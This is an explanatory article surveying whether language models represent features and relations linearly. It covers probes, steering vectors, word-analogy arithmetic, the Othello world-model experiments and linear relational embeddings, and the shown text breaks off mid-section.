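# How far language models represent relations and structured knowledge linearly

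## What does it mean to say that a relation is represented linearly?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their internal activations. In a language model, a feature might be the language of a text, the sex of the person it describes, or the fact that a certain musician plays the trumpet. If the hypothesis holds, a researcher can detect a feature by projecting an activation onto a vector, and change the feature by adding a vector. The idea goes back to the word embeddings of the early 2010s, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", but the name became common much later. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December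 2025. A large share of them assume the hypothesis to justify a linear tool and do not test it.

The linear representation hypothesis is harder to state for relations than for single features. A relation links two things, such as France and Paris, and the link can be linear in several senses that do not all imply one another.

### Tokens, hidden states and triples

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network with a non-linear function inside it, processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the token's vector. A token's hidden state, or activation,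 is its vector after a given layer.

At the end, the unembedding turns the last hidden state into a prediction. It contains one vector for every token in the vocabulary. With h for the last hidden state and u(y) for the vector of token y, the model's probabilities are

P(y | text) ∝ exp(h · u(y)).

A token is likely when its vector has a large dot product with h, the model's final hidden state. This last step is linear apart from the exponential. The earlier layers are nonlinear, so the architecture does not force a middle layer to represent information linearly.

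Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). A model that has learned this fact will continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes this process in two stages. In the first, called enrichment, the early and middle layers add facts about Davis, such as his instrument and his birthplace in Alton, Illinois, to the hidden state at the end of his name. In the second, later layers extract the fact needed to complete the prompt. Below, s is the enriched hidden state of the subject, and o is the late hidden state from which the model predicts the object.

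### Four claims that share a word

Papers on linear representation make at least four different claims about such states.

- An attribute is a direction. There are a vector w and a number c such that w · s + c is positive if the subject has the attribute and negative if it does not. For example, one vector w might separate trumpeters from all other musicians. A linear probe is a classifier or regression of this form that researchers train on hidden states.
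- A relation is a fixed offset: o ≈ s + v, with the same v for every subject. The vector that leads from France to Paris should also lead from Italy to Rome.
- A relation is an affine map: o ≈ Ws + b, with one matrix W and one vector b per relation. The same W and b should take Miles Davis to "trumpet" and the tuba player Carol Jantsch to "tuba".
- A concept fills a small subspace. If P is the projection onto a few dimensions, Ps contains all the information about the concept and s − Ps contains none. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tests this claim for verbal number, the difference between "walks" and "walk".

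The offset is the special case of the affine map in which W is the identity matrix, so saying that a relation is an offset is a much stronger claim. Adding a vector shifts every subject's state by the same amount and preserves the differences between subjects. The states of two trumpeters, for example, differ as much after the shift as before it, even though the answer for both is the same word. Other choices of W can shrink or remove those differences. When Hernandez and colleagues fitted both forms to the same small sets of examples, the offset reproduced the model's own predictions less often than the affine map did.

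An affine map also gives attribute directions. If o = Ws + b and u is the unembedding vector of "trumpet", then the score of that token is u · (Ws + b), which equals (Wᵀu) · s plus a constant, ignoring the rescaling that models apply to the last state. So Wᵀu is a probe vector for "plays the trumpet", and the map gives one such vector for every possible answer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) tests this link directly with affine probes from the subject's state to the unembedding vector of the correct answer, and reports a linearly decodable signal in all five language models it covers.

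The subspace claim is the loosest. A one-dimensional subspace is a single direction, but a two-dimensional one can contain a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week arranged in a circle in two models. This result counts against the linear representation hypothesis if the hypothesis means that every attribute is a direction, but is consistent with it if it means only that every concept has a small subspace.

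### All features or some

The usual claim that networks represent features as directions also leaves open how many features it covers. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, separated two readings in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The weak reading is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong reading is that all or nearly all of them are. Smith considered the weak reading well supported and the strong one speculative, and he warned that finding many such directions does little to establish the strong reading. A method that searches for directions will return directions even if the network also represents features in other ways.

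His main reason for doubt, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can use a fact or rule without representing it explicitly. A chess-playing network might represent the board, but it needs no separate feature for the rule that knights move in an L. The rule may exist only in how the network's circuits respond to positions. If a language model handles some relations this way, a search for the direction or matrix behind them will find nothing, even if the model answers every question about them correctly.

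If "all" is taken literally, a single clear counterexample refutes the strong form, and Lee and colleagues list several, including the circular representation of weekdays. Counterexamples can't refute the weak form, because its defender can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some".

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume something close to the strong form, that every representation is a sum of a few directions from a very large fixed set. They prove that, under this assumption, sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite activations as such sums, should recover the most common directions first and keep them as the autoencoders grow. In tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features recovered by an autoencoder with roughly 4,000 features also appeared in all five larger autoencoders, the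 largest of which had 131,000. This is decent evidence that the building blocks are stable, but it isn't evidence about how a model gets from a subject to an object.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, sorted the meanings of "linear" by what a researcher does with the model. They distinguish three senses:

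- Subspace: the differences within matched pairs, such as "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king", all lie in a common subspace.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read off the probability of a concept, for instance that the next word will be French.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts as they were, so that the output switches to French but still concerns a woman.

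For the last layer, they proved that these senses are connected. The link between subspace and measurement follows from the formula for the model's probabilities, in which the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are h · (u(queen) − u(king)). If every female word differs from its male partner along one direction g in the unembedding, then the log-odds are a positive multiple of h · g for every pair, including "reine" and "roi", so g is itself a linear probe.

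Intervention requires a different vector. To raise the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of French against English, a researcher has to add a vector whose dot product is positive with g and zero with the direction for French. g generally doesn't meet the second condition. Training also doesn't determine the angles between concepts. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every last hidden state by the inverse transpose of A, the model's predictions stay the same, but the angle between "female" and "French" can change. Park and colleagues therefore looked for a way to measure angles that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Under that measure, the vector for reading a concept and the vector for changing it coincide.

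Their experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model fit the theory, but Lee and colleagues raise two reservations. Later work found that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in spaces with so many dimensions, which makes the perpendicular angles weaker evidence for the theory. The proofs also cover only the last layer. Most experiments find that probes and added vectors work best in the middle of the network (around the 15th of 28 layers in one broad comparison), and nobody has a settled explanation for the difference.

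Yao, Li and Liu (2026) extend the point about coordinates in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A probe and a steering vector (a vector that researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour) are both lists of d numbers, but they transform differently when the coordinates change. If each hidden state h becomes Ah, the steering vector v becomes Av, while the probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Treating the two as the same object therefore requires a choice of how to measure angles and lengths, which researchers seldom state. Yao and colleagues give the example of a study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who used one vector in two ways. They added it to activations at full length, where its length affects the result, and they removed its direction from activations, where its length has no effect. Both operations worked, and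 the study counted both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues do not call either operation wrong, but they argue that the two rest on different assumptions and so do not automatically support each other.

### Linearly represented, linearly accessible

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, draw a related line between how a model stores features and how anything can read them out. In their terms, a model represents features linearly if each activation is a weighted sum

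f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where zᵢ says how strongly feature i is present and aᵢ is its representation vector. A feature is linearly accessible if there is also a probe vector bᵢ whose product with f comes out within a small error of zᵢ.

Their illustration uses two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose the representation vector of "cat" is (1, 0) and that of "happy" is (1, 1). Projecting onto the cat vector is a poor way to detect cats, since a happy text with no cat in it also scores 1. The probe vector (1, −1) works better because its product with the cat vector is 1 and with the happy vector 0. Similarly, the probe vector (0, 1) detects "happy" without responding to "cat". So the right vector for reading a feature can differ from the vector along which the model stores it. This difference matters for steering. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the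 happy reading unchanged, while adding the cat probe (1, −1) raises the cat reading by 2 and lowers the happy reading by 1. Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's two vectors can be almost perpendicular, though not if both have lengths close to 1.

When there are many features, a model can store them as a weighted sum of directions even if linear probes fail to recover them. Suppose each text activates at most k of m possible features. A classic result on sparse signals is that about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover all the features if the decoder can be non-linear. Garg and colleagues show that linear probes need nearly k² dimensions, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. Ignoring the logarithms, ten times as many active features require ten times the width with a non-linear decoder and roughly a hundred times the width with linear probes. This is compatible with the hypothesis,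 because the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its width in both cases.

### Four points that no probe can separate

A smaller example shows that a hidden state can fully contain information that a linear probe cannot extract. Suppose a hidden state has two dimensions and stores two yes-or-no facts, x and y, one on each axis, as 0 or 1. The four possible states are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The exclusive-or of x and y, meaning that exactly one of the facts is true, holds at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and fails at the other two points.

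A linear probe computes w₁x + w₂y + c and answers yes if the result is positive. To be right at all four points it has to satisfy

- w₂ + c > 0 and w₁ + c > 0, at the points where the property holds,
- c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, at the points where it fails.

Adding the conditions on the first line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, and adding those on the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no such probe exists, and a line can classify at most three of the four points correctly. The formula x + y − 2xy gives the property exactly. If the next layer adds the product xy as a third coordinate, which takes one simple non-linear unit, a linear probe with weights (1, 1, −2) works without error. Linear probes can already read x and y at the original layer, since each has its own axis, so the failure is specific to this property at that layer.

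A probe can also work perfectly where no common offset exists. Place two male words at (0, 0) and (0, 1) and their female partners at (1, 0) and (1, 5). The first coordinate separates the male words from the female ones. But the steps from male to female are (1, 0) and (1, 4), which point in different directions, so no single vector turns each male word into its partner. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), on image models, makes the same distinction and notes that researchers have shown separability for many models, but that separability does not guarantee directions suitable for manipulating a concept.

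### What a testable claim has to state

Lee and colleagues conclude that the question of whether the hypothesis is true has no answer as posed. A claim becomes testable once it specifies a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The feature needs the most care, because one name often refers to several things. Park and colleagues use "gender" to mean the difference between "king" and "queen", while another study uses it to mean the bias in how a model continues "I asked the nurse a question". Finding a direction for one of these is not evidence that the other has one. A result about one model also does not carry over to its successor, whose training data and design may differ.

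They add that researchers must specify whether they are claiming that a model has formed a linear representation or that it uses one. A model has formed a linear representation of a feature if, for some W and b, Wh + b predicts the feature across the dataset with an error below a stated tolerance. A probe can show this. The model uses the representation if changing it in the hidden state changes the output to match, which only an intervention can show.

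A small model that plays the board game Othello illustrates most of these points. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to read from its hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes did well and linear ones poorly, which they took as a sign that the model represented the board non-linearly.

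In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels, replacing black and white with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's.

| Probe | Accuracy at the input | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
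| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

For comparison, guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gives 61.8%, and a linear probe on an untrained network gets about 35%. The exclusive-or again explains the jump. The players alternate, so the current player's discs are black on odd moves and white on even moves. Colour is therefore the exclusive-or of ownership and the parity of the move. A linear probe for colour can't separate the four points of the exclusive-or, but it can still tell empty squares from full ones, which probably explains why it beats the guess at all.

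So the earlier "non-linear" result depended on the labels as much as on the model. But a researcher who can redefine the feature after every failure can rescue almost any claim of linearity. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with a thought experiment in which a network that computes gravity has a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could be called either a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity that appears in Newton's law.

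An intervention gives some protection here, because it tests whether the model's computation uses the proposed feature. For 1,000 positions, Nanda and colleagues picked a change to the board, such as switching a disc's owner, and added the matching probe direction to the hidden states at every layer. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it, slightly fewer than the 0.12 from the older and more laborious non-linear edit. The model was therefore using the representation, though apparently not for everything. From about the middle of the game onwards, it often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that it also has a simpler way to find legal moves.

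A model can also form a linear representation without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeats the experiments on smaller versions of the model. A version with one layer and one attention head picks legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe can recover the state of the board from its activations. Interventions show that its choice of move does not depend on this representation, although it does in a version with four layers.

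## Can analogies be solved by adding and subtracting vectors?

The most famous evidence for linear structure in language is that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", lies close to the vector for "queen". The original vectors were word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, whereas a language model's hidden states change with the context. The sum works if the step from male to female is a fixed offset v, so that woman = man + v and queen = king + v. Subtracting "man" from "woman" then gives v, and adding v to "king" gives "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram.

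The psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed the rule in 1973, before word embeddings existed, as a model of how people solve analogies. They found that it worked well for a small set of animal names.

For a worked example, suppose each word has two coordinates, the first for how female it is and the second for how royal:

- man = (1, 1)
- woman = (3, 1)
- king = (1, 5)
- queen = (3.2, 4.9)

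Then king − man + woman = (1 − 1 + 3, 5 − 1 + 1) = (3, 5). No word has exactly this vector, so the method returns the nearest one, which is "queen", about 0.2 away, while "king" is 2 away. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions without such clear meanings, and researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

### The early tests

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, applied the rule to the input vectors of a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model. Their best vectors correctly answered 39.6% of 8,000 grammatical analogies, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", compared with a small fraction of a percent for guessing. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) then introduced word2vec, a set of faster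 training methods, and a test of 8,869 semantic and 10,675 grammatical questions that became the standard benchmark. According to Lee and colleagues, the reported accuracy on such questions was 75% for GloVe, an embedding method that Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) based on counts of how often words occur near each other.

Much of this success came from a narrow choice of relations. Two of the five semantic categories in the standard test concern capital cities, and they make up 57% of the semantic questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a more balanced test called BATS, with 40 relations and 50 word pairs for each. Their GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the standard test and 28.5% on BATS. Accuracy also varied widely between relations. An embedding they built from word counts scored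 up to 79% on capitals, but only 25% on male and female words, the textbook example, and 0% on animals and their shelters (such as fox and den).

The scores also depend on excluding the words in the question from the search for the nearest word, which Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, put them back, the nearest word was the third word of the question in 93% of cases and the second word in another 5%. For example, if the question is "man is to woman as king is to what?", king − man + woman usually gives "king".

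The made-up vectors show how this happens if "woman" is moved to (1.4, 1) and "queen" to (2, 5). The sum is then (1.4, 5), which is 0.4 from "king" and 0.6 from "queen". The offset between "man" and "woman" is much smaller than the offset between "king" and "queen", so the four words form a poor parallelogram. A search that skips "king" will still return "queen", which counts as a success.

Linzen therefore compared the rule with simpler methods. Returning the nearest neighbour of the third word, without using the offset, solved 70% of the plural questions. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still solved 45% of them, because "bananas" is close to "banana". Across all categories, however, the full rule solved 60% of the questions in one embedding and the nearest-neighbour method about 24%, so the offset does help.

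It is less clear that this contribution comes from matching each word with its own partner. If all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, the offset from any country to any capital, even from France to Rome, will point in roughly the same direction. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) separates this effect from pairing consistency, in which the offsets of real pairs are more alike than those of mismatched pairs. It finds that the regional effect may explain part of the success of word embeddings, but that several standard embeddings show consistent pairing on the BATS relations. The parallelogram pattern is therefore real, but weaker than the early scores suggested.

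### What a fixed offset cannot express

Some relations cannot be offsets in any embedding. Take a symmetric relation such as "opposite". If "hot" leads to "cold" and "cold" leads back to "hot", then

cold = hot + v and hot = cold + v.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives hot = hot + 2v, so v = 0 and the two words have the same vector. Cycles have a similar problem. Twelve steps of "next month" lead from January back to January, so 12v = 0.

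Vector addition fails in a different way for many-to-one relations. If Chicago + v = Illinois and Peoria + v = Illinois, then Chicago = Peoria, so all the cities in a state would need to have the same vector. In the reverse direction, adding a vector to Illinois gives a single point, which would have to represent every city in the state.

The male–female relation avoids the first problem only because the test fixes a direction. "Man to woman" is +v and "woman to man" is −v, but no single added vector could represent "the same person with the other sex", just as none could represent "opposite". A matrix can represent such relations. If "hot" is at 1 on some axis and "cold" is at −1, multiplying by −1 takes each to the other.

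These arguments assume exact equality, but an analogy test only requires the right word to be the nearest. The cities of Illinois can have separate vectors as long as they are close together compared with the distance between states. This probably explains why the rule solved 69% of Linzen's city-to-state questions but only 17% of the same questions in reverse. It can't fully explain such gaps, because accuracy on common capitals also fell from 90% to 53% when the questions were reversed, even though each country is paired with only one capital and each capital with only one country. The count-based embedding of Gladkova and colleagues solved about a third of the questions on opposites such as "up" and "down", even though no offset can represent them. Opposites tend to be close neighbours, so a search that excludes the question's own words can still find them.

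### Why counting words produces parallelograms

Nobody trained these embeddings to solve analogies. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, trace the parallelograms to the statistics of text. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn from how often words occur near each other, and the relevant quantity is

M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)),

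which says how much more often words i and j occur together than they would by chance.

Their model describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not. The main assumption is that each attribute affects a word's company independently of the others, so that M is a product with one factor per attribute:

M(i, j) = f₁(i, j) × f₂(i, j) × … × f_d(i, j).

Here fₖ depends only on whether i and j have attribute k. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. "King" and "queen" differ in one attribute, and so do "man" and "woman", so when we subtract one word's sum from the other's, all the remaining terms cancel. For every word j,

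log M(king, j) − log M(queen, j) = log M(man, j) − log M(woman, j).

Suppose being royal makes a word 20 times as likely to occur near "throne" and being female halves the rate. If the rate for "man" is 1, it is 0.5 for "woman", 20 for "king" and 10 for "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" is 0.5 and the difference between "king" and "queen" is 10, but if we take base-2 logarithms of the rates first, both differences are 1.

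An embedding has this pattern if the dot product of the vectors for i and j equals log M(i, j). The equation above then implies that the vector king − queen − man + woman has a dot product of zero with every word vector. Because this vector is a combination of word vectors, its dot product with itself is also zero, so it must be the zero vector. The four word vectors therefore form a parallelogram.

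With log M, the result is exact in the model, however strong the attributes' effects are. With M itself, the result holds only if the attributes have weak effects of similar size and the embedding has few dimensions. The same difference appears in Wikipedia text, where embeddings built from log M solved more of the standard analogies than embeddings built from M. The accuracy of the embeddings built from M rose and then fell as dimensions were added.

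The model also explains the odd earlier finding that analogies still work when researchers remove every co-occurrence of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen". In the model, each word's position depends on its relations with the entire vocabulary, so deleting the entries for a few pairs hardly moves it. Analogies also don't require a word for every combination of attributes. In one simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the possible words and added noise, and analogies still worked very well.

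The assumption of independent attributes fits "queen" better than "den", because no single attribute accounts for both the difference between "fox" and "den" and the difference between "bee" and "hive". The theory also does not cover words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes arranged in a hierarchy. Its proof is about word counts and does not carry over to a transformer's hidden states, which pass through many non-linear layers, although Korchinski and colleagues suggest that the statistics of language also contribute to linear structure there.

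### Human analogies and machine analogies

The parallelogram has had mixed results as a theory of human thinking. In *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), Peterson, Chen and Griffiths asked people to complete analogies and compared how well the parallelogram and a cruder rule predicted their answers. For "A is to B as C is to what?", the cruder rule predicts a word near C if A is closer to B than to C, and a word near B otherwise. The parallelogram was fairly good at predicting the most popular answers, but the cruder rule generally did better on the full range of answers.

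People's judgements of how similar two relations are can also depend on which comes first, and difference vectors can't reproduce this because the similarity between two vectors is the same in either order. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, asked people how similar the relations in two word pairs were, and varied which pair came first. People rated "angry : smile" and "exhausted : run" at 4.76 out of 7 when "angry : smile" came first, and at 2.36 when "exhausted : run" came first. In the first case, they probably thought of a state that puts someone off an action, which fits both pairs. In the second, they probably thought of running as the cause of exhaustion, which doesn't fit the other pair because smiling doesn't cause anger.

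In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) argue that Peterson and colleagues may have found a weakness in people's answers rather than in the theory, perhaps because people recognise good analogies but are bad at producing them. The researchers gave the same 846 problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and collected 40 answers per problem from each. They then asked 390 people to rate human and machine answers on a seven-point scale. They did not use the models' own vectors at this stage. To measure how well an answer D fitted the parallelogram, they took the cosine between B − A and D − C in GloVe.

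Five of the six models got higher average ratings than people, though the largest gap was only 0.18 points. The models' advantage was larger on problems where their answers fitted the parallelogram better than the human answers did (a standardised regression coefficient of 0.21 to 0.23, depending on the other variables). Being closer to C did not increase the advantage, and in one analysis it was associated with a smaller one. Most of the gap came from the many weak answers that only a few people gave. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common human and model answers, no model was rated higher than people, but a better parallelogram fit was still associated with a higher rating.

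This only partly answers Peterson and colleagues, because closeness to C still predicted the full range of answers better than the parallelogram did, for models as well as people. That comparison used the average rank of the given answer in each rule's list of guesses. Liu and colleagues object that this average depends heavily on a few bad misses. 1% of the answers account for half of the parallelogram's average rank for humans and 80% of it for the models. The parallelogram did better than closeness to C near the top of the list.

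Liu and colleagues also measured parallelograms in the hidden states of the four open models, and these predicted human ratings much less well than parallelograms in GloVe vectors did. The coefficient was 0.193 for GloVe, 0.094 for Gemma-3-27B and about 0.04 or less for the other three models. So the results support the parallelogram as an account of what makes an analogy good, but they give little reason to think that these models find their answers by adding vectors, though the study's title could suggest that they do.

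### Parallelograms inside a language model

Hidden states do contain simpler offsets. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" and took the hidden state at the full stop, which summarises the sentence. They modelled this state as a sum of terms, one for each word paired with its role: "actor" as subject, "see" as verb and "chef" as object. In this model, replacing "actor" with "linguist" changes only the first term, so the offset is the same whatever the verb and object are. The sum captured more than 60% of the variance in the states of three language models and more than 90% in three embedding models. Offsets calculated from the fitted sum solved analogies between sentences at least as well as offsets taken from real sentence pairs, even when the search for the answer included the sentences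 in the question.

The experimenters guaranteed that exactly one part of these sentences would change. It is much less obvious that a model's vector for "Paris" is its vector for "France" with one part replaced. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested such relations in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. They suspected that the parallelograms exist but that other information in the hidden state, such as spelling, obscures them.

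To isolate a word's meaning, Feucht and colleagues used attention heads that earlier work had identified as copying word meanings from one place in a text to another. Each head has a matrix that determines what it takes from a hidden state and passes on. They summed the matrices of the top 80 such heads into a single matrix, L, the "concept lens". They then ran each word through the model after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", multiplied its hidden state by L, and applied the usual rule. With the lens, accuracy on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing rose from 47% to 80%. On capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model itself when given five examples in a prompt.

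The test was stricter than those in the early studies because it did not exclude words from the question, which were often the wrong answers it returned. But the search covered only the words in the task, which made the test easier than searching the full vocabulary.

The result depends heavily on the choice of subspace. A second lens, made from heads that copy exact tokens, worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either lens, but plural verbs worked only with the second. Summing the matrices of all the heads was less effective on most tasks, so an arbitrary combination of the model's weights is not enough. Keeping only the 256 strongest of the lens's 4,096 directions did no harm, which suggests that the parallelograms occupy a small part of the space. Accuracy on currencies was much lower without the phrase "You will have to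 pay in" before the word, perhaps because a word like "real" is not clearly a currency on its own.

This is better evidence than a subspace fitted to the analogies, because the researchers who found the heads selected them for copying rather than for solving analogies. But the offset appears only for some relations, after a suitable phrase, at a suitable layer and through a lens that suits the type of relation, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than "relations are offsets in hidden states".

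Several tasks still failed, including opposites, the first letter of a word, and the state in which a national park lies. A lens can't make opposites work, because if L·hot + v = L·cold and L·cold + v = L·hot, then v is still zero and L must map both words to the same vector. A many-to-one relation is possible in principle, but only if L removes every difference between subjects that share an object. A lens for first letters would have to map "remember" and "rabbit" to the same point, which would make it useless for telling their meanings apart, so each relation of this kind would need its own matrix.

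## Which facts can be read out with one linear map?

The idea of giving each relation its own matrix is older than the transformer. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) represented every concept as a vector and every relation as a matrix. Multiplying the subject's vector by the relation's matrix should give a vector close to the object's.

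Paccanaro and Hinton's simplest example used the digits 0 to 9 and operations such as "+3", with 0 following 9. If the digits are evenly spaced around a circle, 36 degrees apart, then "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees. It moves 4, at 144 degrees, to 252 degrees, the position of 7, and moves 9 past 0 to 2. Adding a fixed offset cannot represent such a cycle. After training on 70 of the 90 possible facts, their method found an equivalent arrangement and completed the other 20 correctly. In *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2001) reported that the method generalised better on family relationships than any previously published method, and extended it to trees and lists.

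In these experiments, training adjusted the vectors until the matrices worked. Language models learn only to predict text, so there is no obvious reason for their hidden states to have the same structure. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether they do.

### Deriving the map

GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters from 2021, completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Here s is the state at the last token of Davis's name after some chosen layer, and o is the final state. If the rest of the prompt stays the same, the layers in between compute a function o = F(s). This function is non-linear, but a smooth function is almost linear close to any given point. Around Davis's own state s₀,

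F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀).

J is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in o changes as the j-th number in s increases. Multiplying out the brackets gives

F(s) ≈ Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀),

which is an affine map.

Calculus only guarantees that this map works for states very close to Davis's. The hypothesis is that roughly the same map works for every musician. To estimate it, Hernandez and colleagues took eight musicians, calculated the Jacobian and the constant for each, and averaged them:

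W = mean of Jᵢ, and b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ).

The prompt for each musician began with the other seven musicians and their instruments, to make the model likely to name an instrument. For most relations, the results stopped improving after about five examples. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) drops the requirement that the model answer the examples correctly and reports that the maps work equally well.

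The averaged matrix turned out to be too flat. Moving from one subject's state to another's changed o by more than W predicted, about 2.5 times as much for the sports that athletes play and 4.2 times as much for capital cities. An S-shaped curve shows how this can happen. The function tanh(2x) rises from −0.96 at x = −1 to 0.96 at x = 1, which is an average slope of 0.96, but its slope at either end is only 0.14. Similarly, if a model is already confident that Davis plays the trumpet, small changes to his state may hardly affect its answer, even though a large change would. Hernandez and colleagues themselves point to normalisation, which rescales the states inside the model, so that changes in the size of the input do not carry through to the output. To compensate, they multiplied W by a constant β, set to 2.25 for GPT-J:

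o ≈ βWs + b.

This is the linear relational embedding, or LRE, of the relation "plays the instrument".

The factor β can change which answer comes first. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, use a version that also applies β inside the constant, and rewrite the prediction as

mean of [F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)].

The first term is the same for every subject, and the second depends on the subject's state s. Suppose several of the eight example musicians play the guitar, so the shared term gives "guitar" a score of 3 and "trumpet" a score of 1. With β = 1, Davis's own term adds 1.5 to "trumpet" and nothing to "guitar", so "guitar" scores higher, 3 to 2.5. With β = 2.25, it adds about 3.4 to "trumpet", which then scores higher, about 4.4 to 3.

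In GPT-J, raising β from 1 to 2.25 increased the average match between the maps and the model from 43% to 59%. With β = 0, the map ignores the subject and always gives the same answer, but it still matched the model 17% of the time.

### Two ways to score a map

These percentages are faithfulness scores, which measure how often the map's top token matches the full model's prediction. Hernandez and colleagues applied the map to subjects they had not used to build it and decoded the result with the model's own unembedding. They included only facts that the model itself completed correctly, so for Davis, the map succeeds if it ranks "trumpet" first.

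A high score shows that the map imitates the model's answers, but the model might calculate them in some other way. The causality score tests this by running the map backwards. Take a second musician, the guitarist Cat Stevens, with states s′ and o′. If the map holds for both musicians, then

o = βWs + b and o′ = βWs′ + b.

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes b and leaves o′ − o = βW(s′ − s). The change that would turn Davis's state into a guitarist's is therefore

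Δs = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o).

The researchers add Δs to the state at the end of Davis's name and let the model continue. The edit succeeds if the model's top prediction is now "guitar". They left out the factor 1/β because larger changes worked better, so the edits were 2.25 times the derived length.

Inverting W also amplifies errors along the directions that W shrinks. Suppose W multiplies one axis by 2 and another by 0.01. Its inverse multiplies them by 0.5 and 100, so an error of 0.1 on the second axis becomes 10. Hernandez and colleagues therefore used a low-rank pseudoinverse, which inverts W only along the directions it stretches most. They kept 198 directions for instruments. Keeping more directions improved the edits up to a point, then made them worse as noise from the weak directions dominated.

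After the edit, GPT-J wrote that Davis plays the "guitar live with his band". For comparison, the researchers replaced Davis's whole state with Cat Stevens's, which should work as well as any such edit can, and the maps' edits came close to matching it. Writing the final state or the output vector for "guitar" directly into the position of Davis's name gave different results from the map's edits, so the map's edits do not simply insert the answer.

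### What the maps recover

The dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. It covers facts about the world, common sense (the colour of a fruit), grammar (the past tense of a verb) and social bias (the gender a model assumes for an occupation). Hernandez and colleagues found robust maps for 48% of the relations, with faithfulness above 60%. The scores for GPT-J ranged widely:

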